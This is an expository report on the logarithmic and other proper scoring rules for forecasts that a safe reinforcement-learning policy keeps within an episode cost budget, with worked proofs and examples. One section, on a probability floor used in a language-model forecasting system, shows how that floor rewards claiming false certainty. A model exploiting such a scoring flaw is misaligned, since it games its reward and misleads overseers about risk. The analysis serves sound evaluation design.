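# The logarithmic score and other proper scoring rules for forecasts that a safety constraint will be kept

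## The event being predicted: keeping within a cost budget

The logarithmic score grades a probability forecast with a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is small if they thought the outcome likely and very large if they thought it nearly impossible. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it along with related scores such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The logarithmic score works for any event that either happens or doesn't, including safety events. For example, an engineer might say that an automated system has a 97% chance of finishing a job without exceeding some limit on damage or expense. Before anyone can score that forecast, they have to define the event exactly, and safety research offers several similar-sounding definitions.

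### One episode, a budget of 25

The standard setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one complete run, from a starting position to a natural end or a time limit. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost, separate from the reward, to each step on which something undesirable happens, and adds up these costs over the episode.

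Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a typical cost budget. Their simulated robots come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark suite and run in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. On the navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of violation types the robot triggers. On the locomotion tasks, it is 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. The budget is 25 for the whole episode. This limit is customary. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a training method for such agents, also uses 25 by default on all eight of its tasks, with 15 and 5 as stricter settings. What follows applies equally to costs measured in money, tokens, or the crew-hours of a maintenance schedule.

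C is the total cost of the episode. The outcome Y is 1 if C is at most the budget of 25, and 0 if it is more. Y does not record how severe a violation is, so totals of 26 and 400 both give Y = 0. The forecast p is the assessor's stated probability that Y = 1, so 1 − p is the stated probability of a violation. The true probability that Y = 1 is q, and the true probability of a violation is v = 1 − q.

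The true probability q depends on what the forecaster is allowed to see. Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation drew a new course layout for every episode. Suppose half of all layouts are sparse and half are crowded, and the policy keeps within the budget on 99% of the sparse ones and 61% of the crowded ones. Then q is 0.80 for a forecaster who knows only the policy, and either 0.99 or 0.61 for one who sees the layout first. Both forecasters can be exactly right, but the second is more useful.

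The assessor also gains information during the run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tracks the remaining budget, which is the budget minus the cost so far. On a speed-limit task, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 3 with ten steps to go cannot exceed a budget of 25, so q is 1. Once the total passes 25, q stays at 0 because costs are never negative. A forecast made at step 900 is therefore much easier than one made at the start, and comparing the two mostly measures when each was made. A well-posed forecast fixes in advance the budget, the episode, and the time at which the assessor stops observing the run.

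### Average cost is a different matter

An engineer who reports that a policy "respects a budget of 25" may mean that the next episode will cost at most 25. In the research literature, they more often mean that the policy's average cost is at most 25.

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit d. The agent's designers then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

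E[C] ≤ d,

where the expectation runs over everything random in an episode: the starting position, the environment's behaviour and any randomness in the policy itself. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this framework the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies count as acceptable. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the expected-cost version among the most popular. Part of its appeal is convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so a designer can fold the two into one weighted objective and optimise that.

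Suppose a policy has a cost of 26 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, which satisfies the constraint. But it exceeds the budget in 90% of episodes, so the correct probability that its next episode will stay within budget is p = 0.10.

This is close to the worst possible case. When costs are whole numbers, a violation means a cost of at least 26. By Markov's inequality (the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its mean divided by that level), the violation probability is at most E[C]/26. This bound is exactly 0.9 for a mean of 23.4, and about 0.96 for a policy right at the limit, with a mean of 25. So the expected-cost constraint alone barely limits the probability that a single episode goes over budget.

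A policy can also fail the expected-cost constraint but keep within the budget in most episodes. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 600 in the other 5% has a mean cost of 30, so it fails the constraint if the budget is below 30.

These are invented policies, but trained ones show the same gap. On a task called PointPush1, one of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained had a mean cost of 20, which was within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so those episodes account for practically the entire mean, and the others must have had costs near zero. One can infer from the two averages, but not from the mean alone, that the policy kept within the budget in roughly nine episodes out of ten and far exceeded it in many of the rest.

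Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove that an assessor cannot recover q from step-by-step averages. Their example has two stages, each of which costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under one strategy a single coin toss determines the cost of both stages, so the total is 0 or 2. Under the other, each stage has its own toss. Each stage has the same cost distribution under both strategies, and the expected total is 1 in both cases. With a budget of 1, however, the first strategy overruns half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With h stages and a budget of h − 1, the probabilities of an overrun are one half and 2 to the power −h. Expected costs add across steps regardless of how the steps depend on each other, but the chance of an overrun depends on whether high costs occur together, so a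 forecaster needs the distribution of the whole episode's cost.

Authors do not always distinguish a limit on the cost of each trajectory from a limit on expected cost. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes its episodic constraint as a requirement that the cost of the whole trajectory stay within a threshold, but its formula bounds the expected discounted cost, in which later costs count for less. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its constraint on expected cost does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within the limit.

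Some formulations do concern the episode event. Wachi and colleagues include one that requires the cumulative cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, which means q = 1. Kim and Jang use a chance constraint, which allows a violation probability up to some stated ε and so requires q ≥ 1 − ε. Both are requirements on a policy, but they bound the same probability that a forecaster of single episodes tries to state.

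### Confidence that a policy meets a limit

Another kind of probability expresses how sure someone is, after testing a policy, that it passes. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) includes an agent that must follow a randomly moving particle without coming too close to it more than a set number of times (one in some experiments, four in others). The policy must keep within this limit with probability at least 0.85, and Belzner and Wirsing require 98% confidence that it meets that requirement.

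Their method assumes that each test episode independently keeps the limit with the same unknown probability q. Before testing, it treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s episodes that kept the limit and f that broke it, q has a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The confidence is the probability under this distribution that q is above 0.85. Testing stops when this confidence reaches 98%, when the probability that q is below 0.85 reaches 98%, or after 1,000 episodes.

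Suppose that a policy keeps the limit in all of its first 24 test episodes. The confidence that q exceeds 0.85 is then 1 − 0.85²⁵, or about 98.3%, and the policy passes. The probability that the next episode will keep the limit is the mean of the Beta distribution, 25/26, or about 96%. Raising the required level from 0.85 to 0.99 lowers the confidence to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, but doesn't change the probability for the next episode. If 8,600 out of 10,000 test episodes keep the limit, an assessor can be more than 99% sure that q exceeds 0.85, but should still forecast only an 86% chance that the next episode will keep it.

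So "98% safe" is ambiguous. Belzner and Wirsing's 98% describes the state of the evidence about a policy, and more testing would move it towards 0 or 1. The 86% describes episodes, and more testing won't change it if 0.86 is the policy's true rate. Vignola and colleagues use a third kind of probability, guaranteeing that the expected-cost constraint is met with high probability over the randomness of learning and of their model sampling.

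### Which of these can be scored

The episode claim has the practical advantage of being easy to check. When the episode ends, the assessor adds up the cost and determines Y by whether the total exceeds 25. A hundred episodes give a hundred outcomes for checking a hundred forecasts.

Vignola and colleagues point out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many trajectories, so in practice it can only be estimated from finitely many. The more the cost varies between episodes, the more episodes the estimate needs. For the policy that costs 600 in one episode out of twenty, the standard error of the mean after 100 episodes is about 13, which is too large to tell whether the true mean of 30 lies above 25. It takes around 2,700 episodes to shrink the standard error to half of that gap, and those episodes test only one claim about one policy.

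Confidence statements are no easier to score. Scoring "98% sure that q is at least 0.85" requires knowing whether q is at least 0.85, and if q is really 0.86, that means estimating it to within a percentage point. Kim and Jang use a general bound for estimating a cost distribution from n independent samples, under which the chance of an error larger than δ is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). By this bound, at 95% assurance, 100 episodes give the violation probability only to within about 14 percentage points, and one-point accuracy takes about 18,400 episodes. A calculation tailored to the case would require fewer episodes, but still several thousand.

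Policy-level testing is still useful, because the mean of Belzner and Wirsing's Beta distribution can serve as a forecast for the next episode, and anyone can check that forecast as results arrive. But a single result cannot reveal q. A violation after a forecast of 0.97 may be one of the 3% that the forecast allows for, or the forecast may have been badly wrong, and only an average over many forecasts can begin to distinguish the two.

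### From verdicts to scores

The simplest way to grade such forecasts is to turn each into a verdict ("will keep the budget" if p is above one half) and count the correct verdicts, but this treats 51% and 99.9% alike.

Three assessors forecast whether each of 1,000 episodes will keep the budget, and 970 do. The assessors cannot tell the episodes apart, so the first gives every episode a 51% chance of keeping the budget, the second 97% and the third 99.9%. All three consider every episode more likely than not to keep the budget, so all three are 97% accurate. If a violation does 50 times as much harm as cancelling the run, the run is worth starting only when the probability of a violation is below 2%. An operator who trusts the second assessor sees a 3% risk and cancels, which does 1 unit of harm per episode. An operator who trusts the third sees a 0.1% risk and goes ahead, which does an average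 of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units. The third assessor's overconfidence therefore leads to 50% more harm, even though the two assessors are equally accurate.

A scoring rule is a function S(p, Y) that takes the forecast p and the outcome Y and returns a score. Y has only two values, so a rule consists of two curves: S(p, 1), the score for each forecast when the budget holds, and S(p, 0), the score when it breaks. An assessor's overall result is the average of S over all the episodes they forecast. Counting wrong verdicts is a very coarse scoring rule. It gives 0 to a forecast on the correct side of one half and 1 to a forecast on the other, so it scores 51% and 99.9% the same. Many smoother rules distinguish these forecasts, but many of those give assessors an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Statisticians therefore restrict themselves to proper rules, under which an assessor expects to do best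 by reporting the probability they believe.

Some authors define scores as rewards, so that higher is better, and others define them as losses, so that lower is better. The two conventions rank forecasters identically, but mistaking one for the other reverses the ranking. This report treats scores as losses from here on.

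## What the logarithmic score rewards and penalises

The logarithmic score assigns a forecast p a loss of −ln p if the run keeps its cost budget and −ln(1 − p) if the run breaks it. As a single formula,

S(p, Y) = −Y ln p − (1 − Y) ln(1 − p).

When Y = 1 the second term vanishes, and when Y = 0 the first does. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula under the names log loss and binary cross-entropy. These are the losses for five forecasts:

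| Forecast p | Loss if the run keeps the budget | Loss if the run breaks the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The losses in the middle column cannot fall below zero, so raising the forecast above 0.9 reduces them only slightly. The losses in the right-hand column have no upper limit, and each extra nine in the forecast (going from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the loss from a violation.

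Raising a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 improves the score by 0.009 if the run keeps the budget and worsens it by 2.303 if it doesn't. The change improves the expected score only if (1 − v) × 0.00905 is greater than v × 2.303, where v is the probability of a violation. This requires v to be below about 0.39%, or one run in 255. An assessor who believes that v is 0.5% should therefore expect a better score from 0.99 than from 0.999, and a better one still from 0.995. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, written for users of a public forecasting website, works through the same step to warn against careless extreme forecasts. Raising the forecast again, to 0.9999, improves the score by a tenth as much if the budget is kept and worsens it by the same 2.303 if it isn't, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.039%.

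### Surprise, likelihood and wealth

Scholars usually trace the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions* (1952), based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, he suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and mentioned a connection with information theory.

In information theory, minus the logarithm of an event's probability measures how surprising the event is, or how much one learns from seeing it. The base of the logarithm affects only the unit, which is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a forecast gives a probability of 0.99 that a budget will be kept, a violation carries 4.605 nats, or 6.6 bits, and is about as surprising as a fair coin landing heads six or seven times in a row. Keeping the budget carries about 0.014 bits.

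Even a perfect forecaster has a positive average loss. If the true probability q is 0.97 and the assessor says 0.97, the average loss is 0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 3.507, or about 0.135 nats. This is the Shannon entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the run is to someone with the assessor's information. An average loss of 0.135 may therefore reflect excellent forecasts of uncertain runs or poor forecasts of predictable ones.

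Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that if the runs are independent, the probability a forecaster gave to the whole record is the product of the probabilities they gave to the individual outcomes. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the forecaster's total loss across the runs is minus the log-likelihood of the record.

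The three assessors each gave one fixed forecast for 1,000 episodes, of which 970 kept the budget. Counting correct verdicts does not distinguish them, but their total logarithmic losses are about 675 nats for the one who said 51%, 135 for the one who said 97%, and 208 for the one who said 99.9%. The 73-nat gap between the last two means that the 97% assessor gave the actual record a probability about 10³² times as high as the 99.9% assessor did.

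The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the same outcomes is a Bayes factor, the amount by which those outcomes should shift someone's relative trust in the forecasters. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that the logarithmic score is the only scoring rule consistent with this way of reweighting experts. Suppose an operator trusts two assessors equally, and for every run one gives a probability of 0.99 that the budget will be kept and the other gives 0.90. A violation shifts the odds by a factor of 10 towards the assessor who said 0.90. Each kept budget shifts them back by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so it takes 25 kept budgets to outweigh one violation.

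The independence assumption matters when runs share a cause of failure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 3% chance that a policy has a hidden flaw that would make all of the next 100 runs break the budget, and that otherwise all 100 will keep it. Before any run starts, the correct forecast for each one is 0.97. If the flaw is real, the penalties for those 100 forecasts add up to 100 × 3.507, or about 351 nats. But the assessor gave this record a 3% chance, which corresponds to a penalty of only 3.5 nats, so the total exaggerates the evidence against them a hundredfold. The problem disappears if the assessor sees each result before forecasting the next run. The first violation then adds 3.5 nats and reveals the flaw, and the remaining 99 forecasts add nothing. When every forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account, the product of the probabilities is the probability of the whole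 record, however the runs depend on each other.

Greenberg also notes that forecasting two independent outcomes separately gives the same total score as forecasting their combination. For example, ten independent runs that each have a 0.99 chance of keeping the budget have a 90.4% chance of all keeping it. If they all do, ten separate forecasts and one joint forecast of 0.904 both receive a total penalty of 0.1005. The totals match only if the joint forecast gives a probability for the exact combination of outcomes that occurred. If one run breaks the budget, the separate forecasts receive a total penalty of about 4.70, but a joint forecast that all ten will keep it receives only 2.35, because it doesn't predict which runs fail or how many. Scores for a batch and scores for individual runs are therefore not interchangeable.

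A third interpretation of the logarithmic score comes from betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on every run, and the assessor stakes a fraction f of their wealth on the budget being kept. Their wealth is multiplied by 1 + f if they win and 1 − f if they lose. In a 1956 paper, J. L. Kelly studied the stakes that make a bettor's wealth grow fastest in the long run. At even odds the best fraction is f = 2p − 1, where p is the assessor's probability that the budget will be kept. An assessor with p = 0.97 stakes 94%, so their wealth is multiplied by 1.94 or 0.06. In general the multipliers are 2p and 2(1 − p). Each is the assessor's probability for what happened divided by the bookmaker's 0.5, so its logarithm is the bookmaker's logarithmic loss minus the assessor's.

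*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the expected value of this difference as

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2,

which is about 0.558 at p = 0.97. If 0.97 is right, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.75 per run in the long term. If the assessor says 0.999 instead, they stake 99.8%, and a violation leaves them with a five-hundredth of what they had. An assessor who says 1 stakes everything, and the first violation ruins them however much they have won before.

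### Why locality does not help here

Advocates of the logarithmic score also often cite its locality. A local scoring rule depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, not on how they divided the rest among the other outcomes.

Suppose two assessors forecast whether a run will stay within budget, go slightly over, or go far over. The first gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the second gives them 0.52, 0.48 and 0. The run stays within budget. The logarithmic score always favours the assessor who gave the true outcome a higher probability, which here is the second (a loss of 0.654 against 0.693). But a quadratic rule that adds up the squared errors over all three outcomes favours the first (0.375 against 0.461). Bickel observes that students are likely to see such a reversal as unfair in an exam.

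Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only local proper rule, apart from versions that rescale it or add a constant. Their proof assumed that the score is a differentiable function of the probability. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) showed that this assumption is unnecessary and used the simpler result to argue for the rule.

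The argument does not apply to a forecast with two outcomes. If the assessor states p, the violation probability must be 1 − p, so every scoring rule S(p, Y), including the quadratic rule, depends only on the probability assigned to the realised outcome. In Bickel's simulations, the logarithmic and quadratic rules ranked assessors identically on a single question with two outcomes. With ten assessors, the average correlation between the two rules' rankings fell to 0.963 for four outcomes and 0.927 for eight.

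Someone who prefers the logarithmic score for budget forecasts therefore needs a different reason, such as its link to likelihood, which still holds with two outcomes. Locality becomes relevant again if the forecast has several severity classes, but its desirability is then debatable because a local rule gives no credit for near misses. If a run goes far over budget, a forecaster who expected a slight overrun gets the same loss as one who expected none, provided both gave the severe class the same probability.

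### When a forecaster declares a violation impossible

The last row of the table shows the most disputed feature of the score. An assessor who forecasts p = 1 incurs no penalty as long as runs keep the budget. After one violation, their total penalty is infinite, and so is their average over any number of runs.

The case for this penalty is that p = 1 is a much stronger claim than the evidence can usually support. Under Belzner and Wirsing's method, a policy that keeps the limit in all of n test episodes has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of keeping it in the next. This probability is 0.9999 after 10,000 successes and stays below 1 for any finite n. An assessor who follows this formula and then sees a violation loses ln 10,002, or 9.2 nats, which is large but finite. An assessor who says 1 claims a certainty that no number of successful tests could establish. They also cannot revise that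 forecast by Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

A forecast of p = 1 is sometimes justified, for example when too few steps remain for the agent to exceed its budget. It then incurs no penalty. But the forecast relies on the cost counter working properly, so an assessor who has seen logging errors might prefer to write 0.9999.

The case against the penalty is that one mistake can outweigh any record. Suppose an assessor gives probability 1 that each of 10,000 runs will stay within budget, and one run breaks it. Their average loss is infinite, so they rank below someone who said 0.5 every time and averaged 0.693. If they had said 0.9999 instead, their average loss would have been about 0.001. An assessor may say 1 rather than 0.9999 out of overconfidence, but they may also have rounded to two decimal places. The infinite loss also hides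 differences between poor forecasters, because an assessor who was certain and wrong once ties with one who was certain and wrong fifty times.

Greenberg rejects the standard logarithmic score for an app that trains people to judge probabilities, partly because one wrong forecast can produce an arbitrarily large loss, from which a beginner might never recover. Forbidding p = 1 doesn't fully satisfy him, because a forecast close enough to 1 can still produce such a loss. He wants comparisons between forecasters to depend on many predictions rather than one or two outliers. He also speculates that a few huge losses could make people too afraid to give high-confidence forecasts.

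His concern about beginners' motivation matters less for a safety assessor, and scoring safety forecasts is partly meant to penalise confident mistakes heavily. His concern about outliers still applies, because an infinite loss outweighs everything else in an assessor's record when assessors are compared.

### Limiting the permitted forecasts

The simplest remedy is to forbid forecasts too close to 0 or 1. Metaculus currently accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which limits the logarithmic loss to −ln 0.001, or 6.908. Its Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and higher is better. Metaculus lists the best possible Baseline score as +99.9 and the worst as −897, so the penalty for a maximally confident mistake is still about nine times the reward for a maximally confident success.

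Greenberg's alternative also sets a maximum probability, and the program either rejects anything higher or lowers it to the maximum. He then subtracts the score a random guess would have earned for the same outcome, and rescales the result so the best possible prediction earns a chosen number of points. With the logarithmic score, a maximum of 0.99 and a top mark of 10, a correct prediction at 0.99 earns 10 points and a wrong one loses about 57. The subtraction doesn't affect the incentives, because the forecaster can't change the score of a random guess.

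A cap of this kind gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes 0.98 does best by saying so, and someone who believes 0.9995 does best by saying 0.999, the closest value available. However, the cap hides differences beyond it. A policy with a violation probability of one in 1,000 and another with one in 100,000 both receive a forecast of 0.999, although over a million runs the first would produce about 1,000 violations and the second about 10. A cap for safety forecasts therefore has to allow forecasts of violation probabilities below the smallest one that matters to the operator. The length of the test record gives a rough guide, since 10,000 successful episodes can support a forecast of 0.9999 but not much more.

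A related remedy is to mix every forecast with a small amount of a uniform distribution. On questions about a quantity, Metaculus adds a uniform density of height 0.01 to each forecast distribution, which prevents extreme scores. A scorer could treat budget forecasts similarly, for example by giving the stated probability 99.8% of the weight and a 50% forecast the other 0.2%. An assessor who knows about the mixing would then gain by overstating slightly. One who believes the probability is 99% would do best to submit 99.1%, which the mixing brings back to 99%. A plain cap avoids this small distortion.

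### Flooring the probability of what happened

Programmers often prevent infinite losses by setting a floor on the probability inside the logarithm. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that this can reward dishonesty. Their system trains a language model to search for evidence and forecast events, and one of its scoring options uses a floor of 0.001. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome less than 0.001, the score treats that probability as 0.001. In terms of losses, the rule is

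−ln max{probability given to what happened, 0.001}.

Ye and colleagues consider an event whose true probability is below the floor. Suppose the true probability of a violation is v = 0.0005. One assessor honestly reports a probability of p = 0.9995 that the constraint will be kept, and another claims p = 1.

If the run breaks the budget, both assessors lose 6.908, because the probabilities they gave that outcome, 0.0005 from the honest assessor and 0 from the one who claimed certainty, are below the floor. If the run keeps the budget, the honest assessor loses −ln 0.9995, or 0.0005, and the other loses nothing. The false claim of certainty therefore never scores worse than the honest report and usually scores slightly better. Its expected loss is 0.00345, compared with 0.00395 for the honest report. The difference is −(1 − v) ln(1 − v), or about 0.0005 per run.

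The incentive to claim certainty extends beyond the cases in the proof. Suppose that v is 0.002, twice the floor. An honest assessor's expected loss is 0.0144, while an assessor who claims certainty has an expected loss of 0.002 × 6.908, or 0.0138. The two losses are equal at a violation probability of about 0.27%, roughly e times the floor (e is about 2.718). If a policy breaks its budget less often than that, which is about once in 370 runs, an assessor can lower their expected loss by declaring violations impossible.

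The Metaculus cap limits the loss from a violation to 6.908, as the floor does, but it doesn't create the same incentive to claim certainty. The highest forecast it allows is 0.999, which gives a loss of 0.001 when the constraint is kept, so a forecaster can't get the zero loss that the floor still allows for p = 1.

The advantage in the worked example is only 0.0005 per run, and random variation would hide it in most comparisons of assessors. Ye and colleagues also trained their main system with a Brier reward, which needs no floor, and used the logarithmic option only in a side experiment. But the incentive always favours overconfidence, and it applies at the low violation probabilities that a well-tested safety system should have. With two outcomes, the scorer can remove this incentive by first moving any p above 0.999 down to 0.999 and any p below 0.001 up to 0.001, then calculating both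 −ln p and −ln(1 − p) from the adjusted value. A report of 1 then earns the same score as a report of 0.999, whatever happens in the run.

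## Why the logarithmic score is proper

Without a floor, the logarithmic score gives an assessor no reason to claim more or less certainty than they have. To state this precisely, let L(p; q) be the expected loss of forecasting p when the true probability is q:

L(p; q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if L(q; q) ≤ L(p; q) for every p and q, so that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that every other forecast does worse. Counting wrong verdicts is proper but not strictly proper. If q is 0.97, every forecast above one half has an expected loss of 0.03, so an assessor who honestly reports 0.97 does no better or worse than one who reports 0.6.

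Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather, which tempts them into "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed the squared-error score as a remedy. In one of his examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart gets the best score by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 (best) to 2. On that scale, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.42, 20% scores 0.44, and 0% scores 0.60.

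Good proposed the logarithmic score two years later. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper came from the question of how a client should pay a weatherman so that he states his actual subjective probabilities. He added that someone named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible weathers, and that he never understood exactly what the problem was. Budget forecasts have exactly two outcomes, but proving that the logarithmic score is proper in that case takes only a few lines of calculus.

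### The proof

The expected logarithmic loss of forecasting p is

L(p; q) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Take q strictly between 0 and 1. Differentiating with respect to p gives

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p).

Over the common denominator p(1 − p), the numerator is −q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. The terms in pq cancel, which leaves

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. The expected loss falls as p rises towards q and climbs again once p has passed it, so its only minimum is at p = q. The second derivative,

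d²L/dp² = q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)²,

is positive everywhere, as it should be for a minimum.

The remaining cases are the endpoints. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 or 1 has an infinite expected loss, because it rules out an outcome with positive probability. If q is 1, the expected loss is −ln p, which is zero at p = 1 and positive elsewhere. The case q = 0 works the same way. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper.

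The proof holds wherever q comes from. If q is the assessor's own belief, they minimize their expected loss by reporting it. If q is the true probability, an assessor who knows q and reports it will, in the long run, have a lower average loss than one who gives any other constant forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets these two results as separate exercises, one on honesty and one on accuracy. If q is the observed frequency in a finished record, it is the constant forecast that would have scored best. For a policy that kept its budget in 970 of 1,000 episodes, that forecast is 0.97.

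Because the second derivative is positive, the average of several forecasts has a loss lower than the average of their individual losses, as *Who has the best probabilities?* also notes. Suppose q is 0.95 and two assessors forecast 0.90 and 0.99. Their expected losses average 0.228, but the midpoint of their forecasts, 0.945, has an expected loss of 0.199.

### Entropy and excess loss

The expected loss splits into a part that no forecaster can avoid and a part that comes from reporting the wrong probability. The unavoidable part is the expected loss of the honest report,

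H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is the Shannon entropy of the outcome. Subtracting it from L(p; q) gives the excess loss:

L(p; q) − H(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the true distribution. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

When q is 0.95, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.0513 + 0.05 × 2.9957, or about 0.199 nats. These are the expected losses for several forecasts:

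| Forecast p | Expected loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| 0.90 | 0.215 | 0.017 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.240 | 0.041 |
| 0.999 | 0.346 | 0.148 |

The excess loss also measures how fast evidence builds up against a wrong forecast. If the true probability is 0.95, an assessor who always says 0.99 loses an average of 0.041 nats more per run than one who always says 0.95. After 100 runs the expected gap is 4.1 nats, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 62 in favour of 0.95.

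The divergence is not symmetric. If the true probability that the constraint will be kept is 0.99 and the assessor says 0.95, the excess loss is 0.025. If the true probability is 0.95 and the assessor says 0.99, it is 0.041. The excess loss is therefore larger when the assessor reports a 5% probability of violation as 1% than when the assessor reports a 1% probability as 5%.

### Every proper rule is a concave curve

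The logarithmic score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and the same picture describes them all. Plot H(q), the expected loss of an honest forecast, against q. For the logarithmic score the graph is an arch, with a height of 0 at both ends and a peak of ln 2, or 0.693, at q = 0.5. Now draw the tangent to the arch at the reported probability p. The height of this line at the right-hand edge of the graph, where q = 1, is the loss if the budget is kept, and its height at the left-hand edge, where q = 0, is the loss if it is broken:

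S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p),
S(p, 0) = H(p) − p H′(p).

For the logarithmic score, H′(p) is ln((1 − p)/p), and substituting it gives back −ln p and −ln(1 − p).

The expected loss of reporting p when the true probability is q is a weighted average of the tangent's values at the two edges, so it equals the tangent's height at q. For a forecast of 0.99, the tangent runs from 4.605 at the left edge to 0.010 at the right, and its height at q = 0.95 is 0.240. The arch is 0.199 high there, and the gap of 0.041 is the excess loss from the table. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the gap is never negative. If the curve has no straight pieces, the gap is zero only where the tangent touches the curve.

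Conversely, any proper rule gives a concave honest loss H(q). Under any scoring rule, the expected loss of a fixed report is a straight line in q. If the rule is proper, the honest report has the lowest expected loss at each q, so H(q) is the lower boundary of these lines, and the lower boundary of a set of straight lines is always concave. Choosing a proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a concave curve. The curve q(1 − q) gives the Brier score. Counting wrong verdicts gives a tent-shaped curve, and that rule is not strictly proper because the two sides of the tent are straight.

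McCarthy's 1956 paper contained an early form of this result, and Leonard Savage gave another in 1971, in a treatment he called "figurative". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives a rigorous version, including the formulas for two outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their curve is convex and has the opposite sign.

Concavity also guarantees that extra information never raises the expected loss of an honest forecaster who uses it correctly. In the earlier example of sparse and crowded layouts, an assessor who cannot see the layout forecasts 0.80 and has an expected loss of 0.500. One who can see it forecasts 0.99 or 0.61, with expected losses of 0.056 and 0.669, which average 0.362. Seeing the layout lowers the expected loss by 0.138 nats per episode.

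### Rules that reward misreporting

Absolute error, |p − Y|, looks like a natural way to grade a forecast, but it is improper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p. If q is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1. If q is below one half, the best report is 0. An assessor who believes 0.95 expects a loss of 0.095 for saying so and only 0.05 for claiming certainty.

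Exaggerating the forecasts also hides differences in risk between policies. A policy with a 51% chance of keeping the budget and one with a 99.9% chance both receive a forecast of 1.

A more tempting mistake is to multiply the loss for violations by some factor because violations matter more. With a factor of 10, the expected loss becomes

−q ln p − 10(1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Setting its derivative to zero gives q/p = 10(1 − q)/(1 − p), and so

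p = q / (q + 10(1 − q)).

When q is 0.95, the best report is 0.95/1.45, or 0.655. The honest report has an expected weighted loss of 1.547, compared with 0.934 for a report of 0.655. The weight multiplies the reported odds of a violation by ten, from 1:19 to 10:19, so the assessor forecasts a 34% chance of a violation when the actual chance is 5%.

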